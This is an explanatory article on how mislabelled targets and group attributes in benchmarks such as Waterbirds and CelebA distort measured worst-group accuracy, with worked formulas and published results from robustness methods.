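# How mislabelled targets and group attributes distort measured subgroup robustness

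## What is subgroup robustness, and which labels does it depend on?

Subgroup robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning classifier stays accurate on every group in a population, including small ones. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into classes, such as photographs of faces into blond and not blond. Developers usually train it to make few mistakes overall, so it can meet that goal and still fail badly on a group that supplies few of the examples. A common cause is that the model learns a shortcut. If nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, the model can use signs of gender to predict hair colour and misclassify blond men. Gender here is a spurious attribute, which is a property that correlates with the target (hair colour) in the training data but does not determine it.

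Measuring subgroup robustness requires two recorded labels for each test example. The target label is the answer the model has to predict, and the group attribute is the property that divides the data into groups. This property may be sensitive, like race or sex, or merely spurious, like the background of a picture. Annotators and survey respondents supply these labels and make mistakes in both.

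### Worst-group accuracy

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, define as the lowest accuracy across the groups in the test data. For a classifier f that receives an input x with target label y:

WGA(f) = min over groups g of P( f(x) = y | the example belongs to g )

On a test set, the probability is the number of correct predictions in the group divided by the number of examples in it. Most benchmarks form their groups by combining the attribute with the target, so two genders and two hair colours make four groups.

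The table below shows results for a hypothetical classifier on the test set of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The group sizes come from *ExMap* (2024), and the numbers of correct answers are made up.

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 9,474 | 97.0% |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 7,460 | 99.0% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 2,108 | 85.0% |
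| Blond men | 180 | 81 | 45.0% |
| All images | 19,962 | 19,123 | 95.8% |

The invented model averages 95.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group, blond men, is 45%. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the images, so the model could get every one of them wrong and still average 95.4%. Classifying one more photograph of a blond man correctly raises the average by 0.005 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 0.56. Real models show similar gaps. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary classifier averaged 94.8% on CelebA but reached only 41.1% on its worst group.

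Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the recorded group labels. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero if one group contains only the examples it gets wrong.

The target label determines whether a prediction counts as correct and, where it helps define the groups, which group the prediction counts towards. For example, if a dark-haired man is mislabelled "blond", a model that correctly predicts "not blond" is scored as making an error, and that error counts towards the group of blond men. A wrong gender attribute moves the prediction to another group but doesn't change whether it is scored as correct.

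### The benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The target is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the group attribute is the background, water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have a matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. The test set splits each type evenly between the backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each. Because that mix is artificial, papers commonly report an average that weights the groups by their share of the training data. Rudner and colleagues, among others, swap the two bird types when describing the dataset. They give waterbirds on water as the largest training group, but the largest is landbirds on land. The benchmark remains hard for ordinary training, for which *Fisher-Glass Learning*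 (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy for landbirds on land and 56.5% for waterbirds on land.

According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs, and paid adult annotators labelled each one for 40 attributes. Robustness researchers use blond hair as the target and gender, recorded as male or not male, as the group attribute. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

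CivilComments consists of comments on online news articles, and the target is whether a comment is toxic. In the version that most robustness papers use, from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), the attribute is which of eight identities the comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. It describes the text rather than the author. Pairing each identity with each of the two toxicity labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Many comments mention none and belong to no group. In *WILDS*, an ordinary model had an average accuracy of 92.2% but only 56.0% on its worst group. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still scores models by their minimum over the same 16 groups.

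The tabular tasks come from United States census surveys. The oldest, UCI Adult, has 48,842 rows from a 1994 survey, and its target is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a replacement called ACSIncome, with the same threshold and 1.66 million rows from the 2018 American Community Survey. It also added four tasks in which a model predicts whether someone has public health insurance, lived at the same address a year earlier, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. All five datasets record age, race and sex, any of which can serve as the group attribute. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) uses all five to compare fairness methods.

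UCI Adult also shows why it matters whether the target helps define the groups. Ding and colleagues found that a simple model scored 85% overall and 92.7% on women, which makes the model seem to work better for women. But only about 11% of women earned more than the $50,000 threshold in 1994, so a model that predicted "below $50,000" for every woman would be right about 89% of the time and miss every high earner. Grouping people by both sex and income would reveal this failure as zero accuracy on high-earning women. *WILDS* splits its identity groups by toxicity for a similar reason, because two groups can have equal accuracy while the model wrongly flags harmless comments in one and misses toxic comments in the other.

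### Three ways of training, and the group attributes they need

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It looks for the model that minimises the average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(x), y ), summed over all n training examples,

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Each example has the same weight, so the blond men in CelebA contribute less than 1% of the terms in the sum. ERM uses target labels and no group attributes. Its failures need not show up in training: the CelebA model of Sagawa and colleagues with 41.1% worst-group accuracy on the test set had at least 99.9% on every group of the training set.

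Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the overall average with the average loss of the worst group:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ( f(x), y ), summed over the n_g training examples in g.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore have more influence on training. The method needs a group attribute for every training example and strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A network that fits everything has almost no loss on any group, which leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce. With standard settings, Group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy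 on CelebA's worst group, the same as ERM. With a strong penalty on large network weights, it reached 86.7%.

Last-layer retraining changes only the final layer of an ERM model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that an ERM network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they showed it the same birds on a plain grey background. The network had learned what the birds look like but gave too much weight to the scenery. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), fits a new final layer on data in which all groups are equally large. They take these data from the validation set, the held-out examples developers normally use to compare settings. Each fit uses everything in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others, and they average the results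 of ten fits. On CelebA the smallest validation group has 182 blond men, so each fit uses 728 photographs across the four groups. DFR needs group attributes for the validation data only.

The table gives the scores that Kirichenko and colleagues report.

| Method | Group attributes in training data | Group attributes in validation data | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
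| ERM | no | no | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | yes | yes, to choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | no | yes, to fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The "no" for ERM in validation data holds only if developers pick the final model by average accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) picked every model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, including their ERM models, which reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Selecting by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, from 73.5% to 57.9% for ERM and from 80.5% to 65.6% for Group DRO. They conclude that group attributes matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

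The better methods differ only slightly. *HSFM* (2026), a method that also refits only the classifier, scores 89.2% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% for last-layer retraining. If blond men are the worst group for both, that gap is fewer than two photographs, so even a few wrong records could matter.

### Kinds of noise

Label noise is a mismatch between the recorded target and the true one, and attribute noise is the same kind of mismatch in the group attribute. Researchers classify both by what the probability of an error depends on.

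Under symmetric noise, each binary label flips with the same probability. This is the easiest kind to inject in an experiment and probably the least like what annotators do. Under class-dependent noise, the error rate varies with the true class. For example, annotators might miss blond hair in 10% of blond people and wrongly see it in 2% of everyone else. Under group-dependent noise, the rate differs between groups, as it would if hair labels were less reliable for men than for women. Instance-dependent noise varies with the input, so errors are more common in dim photographs or for borderline shades. Jain and colleagues found errors that fit this description in CelebA, where the images that most harmed an age classifier included many labelling errors, such as platinum-blond hair labelled "grey".

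Group-dependent noise is the hardest kind to deal with when measuring robustness, because it can look just like a model that treats a group badly. *WILDS* gives a possible example, in which models used New York police records to predict whether a stopped pedestrian was carrying a weapon. The predictions were worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians. These groups made up more than 90% of the stops, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, and training separate models for them did not help. *WILDS* suggests that the data may be noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. It had no corrected records to test this with, and the predictions would also be worse if the outcomes for these groups were harder to predict.

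### Noise in training, validation and test data

Wrong labels in the training data change the model, because the network learns from a false answer or Group DRO gives weight to the wrong group, while wrong labels in the test data change only the measured score. Even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on test examples with wrong targets, and better training could not fix this.

An error in the validation data can lead developers to choose a worse model from those they have trained. In last-layer retraining, it also affects the model directly, because developers fit the final layer to a few hundred of these examples.

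Experiments can separate these effects. Researchers can measure how much label errors harm the model by corrupting the training labels and scoring on clean test data, and how much they distort the measurement by keeping the model fixed and corrupting only the test labels. Real datasets don't allow this separation, because one annotation effort typically produces the training, validation and test labels, as it did for CelebA. A consistent annotation error that the model learns in training may therefore also be scored as correct at test time.

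### Errors, disagreements and proxies

All of this assumes that a true answer exists. One does when the error is in recording a fact, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. Toxicity is less clear-cut. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment in CivilComments and the majority decided the label, so a comment that split them six to four can get the same label as one on which all ten agreed. A model that predicts the minority's answer on the split comment is not obviously wrong. *WILDS* raises the possibility that annotators disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which would lower the accuracy any model could reach on those groups.

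Proxy targets cause a different problem. Crime prediction systems often learn from arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. Arrest records may be accurate and still omit offences that police never noticed. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the share of offences omitted may differ between groups. Checking the data against the arrest files would not reveal these omissions. The following sections deal mainly with recording errors, where someone can in principle look up the correct label and score the model again.

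## What errors have been found in real benchmarks, and what changed when they were fixed?

Waterbirds ought to have very few labelling errors, because its makers pasted in every background themselves and decided which birds were waterbirds from a list of species, not by judging each picture. The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on a robust training method, lists the species that count as waterbirds: albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins, terns, gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon. All other species count as landbirds.

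In *MaskTune* (2022), Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues reported that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and that some pictures contained more than one bird. They corrected the labels and removed the pictures with multiple birds, but did not list the affected species or count the affected images.

### Three landbirds with "tern" in their names

A more recent paper makes it possible to guess the species. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a new test from the CUB photographs and printed each species' habitat label. Their list labels three landbirds "water": the Eastern Towhee (a bird of thickets), the Western Meadowlark (grassland) and the Western Wood Pewee (woodland). All three names contain the letters "tern", as part of "Eastern" or "Western", so a program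 that looked for terns by searching for those letters anywhere in a name would make exactly these mistakes. It would also pick up the Western Grebe and the Western Gull, but those are waterbirds anyway. The Green-tailed Towhee, whose name lacks the letters, is labelled "land".

Wang and colleagues do not comment on the three labels, so the text-search explanation is an inference. Older evidence suggests that the mistake goes back to the original dataset. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) follows the grouping of Sagawa and colleagues and has 36 seabird species. Only 33 species in CUB belong to the seabird groups named in the rule, and the other three are the same landbirds.

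CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the error affects roughly 177 images, or 1.5% of the collection. About 72 of them would be in the Waterbirds training set and 87 in the test set. All of them are wrongly labelled as waterbirds, so the 87 test images make up about 7% of the 1,284 recorded waterbirds in the test set, while the recorded landbirds contain no errors of this kind.

The errors are systematic, which matters more than how many there are. Every photograph of a Western Meadowlark is wrongly labelled as a waterbird, in both the training and test data. A network can therefore learn that meadowlarks are waterbirds in the same way that it learns that gulls are, and the test counts this mistake as correct. If the 177 errors were instead spread at random across the 200 species, each species would have about one mislabelled image, and a network could not predict which.

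A classifier that identified every bird's true type would score only 93.3% on waterbirds on land, because about 43 of the 642 birds recorded in that group are mislabelled. The published worst-group scores of Group DRO (91.4%) and last-layer retraining (92.9%) are close to that figure. Either these methods have almost nothing left to gain on the benchmark, or they have learned some of the wrong labels, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

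Confusion over names has also caused labelling errors in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that experts checked its wildlife photographs and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. The rate was far above this average in the class "kit fox", a particular species, where 92% of the photographs were mislabelled. Most of them showed young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also the word for a young fox.

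Some other labels in the Waterbirds list are debatable but not errors. For example, the rule classifies five kingfisher species as landbirds, although most of them hunt fish. A biologist might classify them differently, but their labels follow the stated rule, whereas the Western Meadowlark's label contradicts it.

### Extra birds and doubtful backgrounds

Some pictures show several birds because the background photographs, which come from a collection called Places, sometimes had birds in them already. The water scenes are from its "ocean" and "natural lake" categories, and the land scenes are from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". Pasting a sparrow onto a beach with gulls gives a picture labelled "landbird" that shows both a landbird and waterbirds.

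This fault probably affects landbirds on water most, since birds are easier to see over a lake than in a forest. It is also easy to misread, because a network that predicts "waterbird" because of the gulls gets the same score as one that predicts it because of the sea, although only the second is relying on the background.

The recorded backgrounds may contain errors too. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) describes GramClust, a method that guesses each training image's group and then trains with the same algorithm as Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the guessed groups gave better results than the recorded ones, which should not happen if the recorded ones are right. The researchers inspected images where the two disagreed and found some that showed mostly vegetation or sand but had water as their recorded background, perhaps because a photograph in the "natural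 lake" category can show mostly the shore.

This is weaker evidence than the species list. The researchers picked examples from the disagreements, so they did not measure an error rate, and they offer bad group labels only as a likely explanation for the result. They also scored both methods with the recorded test groups, which come from the same scene categories. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in their own dataset by using a vision-language model to check whether any water was visible in each picture. Their groups therefore depend on what the image shows, though the model can also make mistakes.

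### What the correction changed

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained models on the corrected data. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% (±1.3) and Group DRO reached 89.3% (±3.1). Their own method, MaskTune, hides the parts of each training image that an ERM network relies on most, then trains the network for one more pass so that it learns to use other features. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% (±1.9) without using any group attributes. Average accuracies were almost equal, at 94.0% for ERM, 94.4% for Group DRO and 93.0% for MaskTune.

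They compare ERM's 80.8% with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues published for the original data, and attribute the increase to fixing the two faults. If they are right, much of Group DRO's advantage on this benchmark came from faulty data.

How much the advantage shrank depends on which earlier results are used for comparison. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022), which mentions no correction, reports 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for Group DRO. The table compares these results with those from two other papers that tested both methods.

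| Paper | Data | ERM | Group DRO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* | original | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 points |
| *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* | original | 60% | 83% | 23 points |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | original | 74.9% | 91.4% | 16.5 points |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | corrected | 80.8% | 89.3% | 8.5 points |

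The gap is smallest on the corrected data, by between 8 and 19 points. But the rows also differ in ways other than their data, and there are good reasons to doubt that the correction explains most of the change.

Correcting the test labels could account for at most about 4 points of the 20.8-point gain. At 60% accuracy, ERM classifies about 385 of the 642 waterbirds on land correctly. In the most favourable case, its apparent errors include all of the roughly 43 mislabelled birds in that group, and removing them leaves 385 correct out of 599, or 64.3%.

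Removing pictures with several birds could have raised the figure further, but to reach 80.8% this way, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues would have had to remove over 120 more pictures from this one group, all of them misclassified. That is a fifth of the group, whose backgrounds are forests. Most of the increase must therefore come from a change in the model.

Correcting the Waterbirds training labels changes both the trained model and the group sizes. The dataset labels towhees, meadowlarks and pewees as waterbirds, so 95% of them would have been pasted onto water. Correcting the label without making a new picture turns each of those into a landbird on water, which is one of the two rare groups. The training set has 184 landbirds on water, according to Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, whose table swaps the names of the bird types. The corrections would add about 68 more. The corrected dataset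 would then be slightly easier as well as cleaner, because the background would be a less reliable guide to the bird type.

In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) built versions of Waterbirds in which different shares of the birds had a matching background. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 71.3% when 95% of the birds matched, 76.4% at 90% and 83.4% at 80%. Relabelling the three species would lower the share only for landbirds, from 95% to about 93%, so these figures suggest it would raise worst-group accuracy by perhaps 2 points.

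The training set-up can easily account for the rest. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, ERM with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) scored 80.7%, practically the same as on the corrected data, without any label corrections. Copies of the benchmark may also differ. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) uses a version of Waterbirds rebuilt from the published procedure, which was expected to differ slightly from the original because of random seeds.

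Group DRO gives another reason for caution. It scored 89.3% on the corrected data, about 2 points below the 91.4% in two of the papers that used the original. The correction is unlikely to have made the task harder, and the difference is well within the reported spread of ±3.1. But changes in set-up may have hidden any gain from the correction, and they could also have inflated the gain measured for ERM.

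A fair test would train the same method with identical settings on the original and the corrected training labels, then score both models on both sets of test labels. Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues ran this comparison on artificial datasets where they knew the true labels (*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, 2022). The table shows the average accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on their ten smaller datasets.

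| | Scored on noisy test labels | Scored on true test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy labels | 81% | 88% |
| Trained on true labels | 82% | 90% |

Cleaning the test labels raised the score by 7 or 8 points, and cleaning the training labels raised it by 1 or 2. On the larger datasets, cleaning the training labels made no difference to the random forest. The correction could explain ERM's improvement on Waterbirds only if the pattern there were reversed, with a large effect from training labels and a small one from test labels. That is possible, since the artificial datasets had random errors and no small groups or spurious attributes, but these results make the 20.8 points harder to believe.

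### What happened to the corrected dataset

The corrected version is public, and the code page for sfu-mial's *MaskTune* links to it with a note that the original "has some label and image noise". The original is also still available. The description of a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, doesn't mention label errors. That copy does include every bird's species, so anyone who downloads it can correct the labels for the three species in a few lines of code.

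Wang and colleagues used the uncorrected species labels in 2026, and their procedure probably made the problem worse. They study "knowledge editing", or changing a single fact in a trained model, in this case a model that answers questions about images. To find facts that needed changing, they asked models whether each bird was a land or a water bird and kept the pictures where the answer disagreed with the recorded label. Meadowlarks are wrongly labelled as water birds, so when a model correctly calls one a land bird, the picture enters the dataset and the edit teaches the model the wrong answer.

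The group sizes fit this account. Of the 208 test edits with the target "water", 190 show a bird on a land background, where people usually photograph towhees and meadowlarks. Real waterbirds on land would also produce this pattern, because the scenery may have misled the models. Either way, the filter selects for label errors, so a mistake that affects 1.5% of the photographs could affect a much larger share of the edits. Wang and colleagues use the resulting groups to compare methods by how far the worst group falls below the overall score. That gap was 24.3 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 points for their own method.

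### Wrong species in the bird photographs

Waterbirds also inherits errors from CUB itself, where some photographs are labelled with the wrong species. Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) report in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* that earlier researchers had found an error rate of about 4% and obtained corrected labels. (FGVC is fine-grained visual categorisation, the task of telling similar classes apart.) Anderson and colleagues used these labels to make a clean version, CUB++, dropping 119 training and 133 test images of birds that belonged to none of the 200 species.

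Anderson and colleagues then trained ten methods on each version, and accuracy rose by 2 to 3% for all of them. We would expect about this much gain from correcting the test labels alone, since about 4% of them were wrong, but they changed the training and test sets together and so cannot separate the effects. Fixing the species labels raised every method's accuracy by a similar amount, whereas the Waterbirds correction supposedly raised ERM by 20.8 points and did not improve Group DRO.

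Anderson and colleagues trained five models with each method and also counted the test images that all five misclassified. These made up 6 to 9% of CUB and 4 to 7% of CUB++. Some of the images that had seemed too hard for a given method were mislabelled.

Few of these errors are likely to matter for Waterbirds. If an annotator mistakes a Herring Gull for a California Gull, the species is wrong but "waterbird" is still right. The target changes only if the annotator confuses a waterbird with a landbird, and such birds seldom look alike. The 4% is therefore a poor estimate of label noise in Waterbirds. The three misfiled species make up 1.5% of the images and may well do more damage than all the species errors combined.

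### CelebA

CelebA's labels are annotators' judgements about faces, so errors in them are less surprising. Thyagarajan and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen images by hand, judged 15 to be mislabelled, and estimated from this that about 30,000 images in the whole dataset have a wrong label. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

The 15% is the share of images with at least one wrong tag among the few attributes the study checked, out of CelebA's 40, so it is not an error rate for the labels that robustness researchers use. The study's text lists necklaces, neckties, eyeglasses, smiling and the absence of a beard, and its table of results adds earrings and hats. Neither includes blond hair or gender. If each of the 15 mislabelled images had one wrong tag, the average error rate per tag would be between 2 and 3%. Error rates also varied between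 tags, and "No beard" was missing from many of the images that should have had it.

Random checking is slow, so Thyagarajan and colleagues also ranked the images by how suspicious their labels looked. They trained a network on part of the data and used it to predict the tags of images it had not seen. Each tag's score was the probability the network assigned to the recorded answer. They combined the scores for each image, with 80% of the weight on the lowest. Of the 100 most suspicious images, 67 were mislabelled, about 4.5 times the rate in the random sample.

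Ranking images by how little probability a model gives their labels is an efficient way to find errors but a risky way to clean a robustness benchmark. A network that uses gender to predict hair colour will give a low probability to "blond" for a man who really is blond, so the ranking would put correctly labelled blond men near the top. Deleting the top-ranked images without checking them would remove from the worst group the examples that expose the shortcut, and the model's score would go up.

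Published reports describe errors in hair colour and gender labels but don't give error rates. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) examined two face datasets, CelebA and LFW, and describes CelebA's gender and age labels as often incorrect. It also found different people recorded as one person because their names were similar, such as Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones. Some people in the two datasets appear only in black and white photographs, where it can be hard to tell blond hair from light brown. Ghaznavi and colleagues, who trained models on the hair-colour task, report seeing incorrect labels in CelebA but did not count them.

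A single error rate for blond hair would not be enough to judge the benchmark, because the group of blond men is so small. If annotators had wrongly tagged 1% of the roughly 7,500 non-blond men in the test set as blond, about 75 of the 180 recorded blond men would not belong in the group. Wrongly recording 1% of the 2,480 blond women as men would put about 25 women in the group. One person could check the 180 photographs in an afternoon. Finding the blond men whom annotators missed would take longer, because it would mean checking the thousands of men recorded as not blond.

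## How do wrong target labels in the test set change a group's measured accuracy?

If the attribute alone defines the groups, as when a census task compares men with women, a wrong target label can change only whether a prediction is scored as correct. If the target also helps define the groups, as in CelebA and Waterbirds, a wrong label also puts the example in the wrong group, and a small group's measured accuracy can fall much further.

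### Groups defined by the attribute alone

Take a task with two classes and a group on which a model's true accuracy is a. Suppose a share e of the group's recorded labels are wrong. A prediction matches the recorded label either when both are right or when both are wrong. If label errors are independent of the model's mistakes, these cases have probabilities a(1 − e) and (1 − a)e, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

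If a model's true accuracy on a group is 95% and 10% of the group's test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 86%. The test counts 9.5% of the examples as errors although the model was right, and 0.5% as correct although the model was wrong.

Noise at the same rate e in every group also shrinks the accuracy gaps between groups, multiplying them by 1 − 2e. If the true accuracies are 95% and 75%, 10% noise lowers them to 86% and 70%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16. Noise at different rates can create a gap where none exists. A model that is 95% accurate on two groups scores 93.2% on a group with 2% wrong labels and 86% on a group with 10%, so it appears to do about 7 points worse on the second group.

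A perfect model scores 1 − e when a fraction e of the test labels are wrong. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that no classifier has a higher expected accuracy, for any number of classes. The proof assumes that label errors depend only on the true class and that each class gets its correct label more often than any particular wrong one. The limit applies to the noisy population, so a model can exceed it by chance on a small test set.

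The formula can fail even for errors of this simple kind, because a model may be less accurate on one class than on the other. Suppose 11% of the women in an income dataset are high earners, and a model classifies 98% of the low earners and 50% of the high earners correctly. Its accuracy on women is 92.7%. Now suppose 10% of the high earners are mislabelled as low earners and there are no other errors, so 1.1% of the labels are wrong. The formula predicts that measured accuracy will fall to 91.8%, but it stays at 92.7%. The model was wrong about half of the mislabelled women, so the errors raise its score as often as they lower it. Applying the formula to each class separately and then averaging the results, weighted by class size, gives the right answer.

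The formula doesn't include group size, but measured accuracy on a single test set can differ more from the formula's value when the group is small. Suppose a model is right on 171 of 180 examples, or 95%, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Its measured accuracy will usually fall between about 81.5% and 90.5%, depending on which labels are wrong. For a group of 9,767 examples with the same accuracy and label error rate, the range is about 85.4% to 86.6%.

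### Groups defined by the label and the attribute

When a wrong target label puts a test example in a group where it doesn't belong, a correct prediction on that example counts as an error.

Let s be the share of the recorded group that truly belongs there, a the model's accuracy on the true members, and b its accuracy on the group the intruders came from. Then

measured accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)(1 − b).

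The more accurate the model is on the mislabelled examples' true group, the lower its measured accuracy on the group they are wrongly assigned to. The formula assumes that the mislabelled examples are typical of their true group, and that the correctly labelled examples that remain in the assigned group are typical of that group.

Suppose CelebA's test set had perfect labels, with 180 blond men and 7,535 non-blond men, and a model was 90% accurate on the blond men and 98% accurate on the others. Mislabelling 1% of the non-blond men as blond would add about 75 men to the 180 in the blond group. The model would still classify 162 of the original 180 correctly, and its one or two errors on the mislabelled men would count as correct because they match the wrong labels. Its measured accuracy on blond men would therefore fall from 90% to about 64% (163.5 out of 255).

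| Non-blond men recorded as blond | Intruders | True members' share of the group | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 95.7% | 86.3% |
| 0.5% | 38 | 82.6% | 74.7% |
| 1% | 75 | 70.6% | 64.1% |
| 2% | 151 | 54.4% | 49.9% |

The same 75 errors lower the model's average accuracy over all 19,962 test images by less than 0.4 points. They lower the worst group's measured accuracy much more because the group they come from is 42 times as large. Label errors have less effect in Waterbirds, whose test groups are closer in size. If 1% of the 2,255 landbirds on land were labelled "waterbird", 23 mislabelled images would join the 642 waterbirds on land. Assuming the same two accuracies as before, that group's measured accuracy would fall from 90% to 87%.

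CelebA's baldness labels suggest that, in practice, mislabelling a small share of a large group can make many of a small group's labels wrong. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people check 500 faces labelled bald and 972 labelled not bald, and settle any disagreements. They judged 43.4% of the "bald" labels to be wrong but only 0.41% of the "not bald" labels. About 3% of the faces in another of their samples were labelled bald. At that frequency, mislabelling about 1.3% of the people who are not bald is enough for them to make up 43% of the faces labelled bald. Wu and colleagues caution that some of these errors may come from a vague definition of baldness.

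### What scores near 90% imply about the labels

The recorded group of blond men includes any men mislabelled as blond, so published scores limit how many there can be. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists CelebA results for twelve methods. The highest worst-group accuracies are 91.0% for PDE and 90.4% for the paper's own method. The method of Rudner and colleagues reached 90.2%.

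If blond men are the worst group, a model that scores 91% on them disagrees with about 16 of the 180 recorded labels. Those 16 include every non-blond man who is mislabelled as blond but whom the model classifies correctly. If the model is 98% accurate on non-blond men, including the mislabelled ones, the group can contain at most about 17 mislabelled men, even if the model makes no mistakes on real blond men. If it gets 5% of the real blond men wrong, the limit falls to about 8. These limits correspond to labelling error rates of roughly 0.2% and 0.1% among non-blond men.

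Checks of the blond label over the whole dataset suggest a higher rate. *MAAD-Face* (2020), a paper about another face dataset, describes a test in which three people examined 50 CelebA photographs recorded as blond and 50 recorded as not blond. It reports a precision of 94%, meaning that 3 of the 50 "blond" labels were wrong. If the same share were wrong in the test set, about 160 of the 2,660 people recorded as blond would not be blond, which is about 1% of all those who are not blond. Because the sample is small, that last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.6%.

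Wu and colleagues looked for pairs of CelebA images that are copies of the same photograph. In 112 of 5,068 pairs, only one copy was labelled "blond". If one label in each of these 112 pairs is wrong, at least 1.1% of the 10,136 labels are errors. Pairs in which both copies have the same wrong label would raise that figure. However, some copies differ in brightness, which can make the same hair look lighter. The definition of "blond" is also uncertain. Two annotators who independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images disagreed about blond hair in 101 of them.

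If 1% of non-blond men were mislabelled as blond, only about 105 of the 180 men recorded as blond would actually be blond. A model that classified all 105 correctly and recognised 98% of the other 75 as non-blond would score only 59%, because the test set would count those 75 men as blond. Published models score 30 points higher. Either annotators made far fewer such errors for men than the overall rate suggests, or the models make the same errors as the annotators. The first explanation is plausible because neither check separated men from women, and most people recorded as blond are women, but the scores alone can't rule out the second.

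*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives direct evidence that models do not reproduce every labelling error. It examined the images that a model with 89% worst-group accuracy had supposedly misclassified, and found blond people labelled "non-blond". The model had classified these people correctly, but the wrong labels lowered its measured accuracy on the large non-blond groups. These cases therefore reveal little about images wrongly included among the blond men.

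### Errors that the model shares

Shared errors can raise a score above the model's true accuracy. Go back to groups defined by the attribute alone, and let r be the share of wrong labels that the model reproduces by making the same mistake as the annotator. Each reproduced error counts as correct when it should not, and every other label error takes away a point the model deserved. Therefore

measured accuracy − true accuracy = e·r − e(1 − r) = e(2r − 1).

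The measured accuracy is too high if the model's predictions match more than half of the wrong labels, and too low if they match fewer than half. The table shows the effect when 10% of the labels are wrong and the model is right on 95% of the correctly labelled examples.

| Label errors the model reproduces | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
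| 90% | 86.5% | 94.5% |

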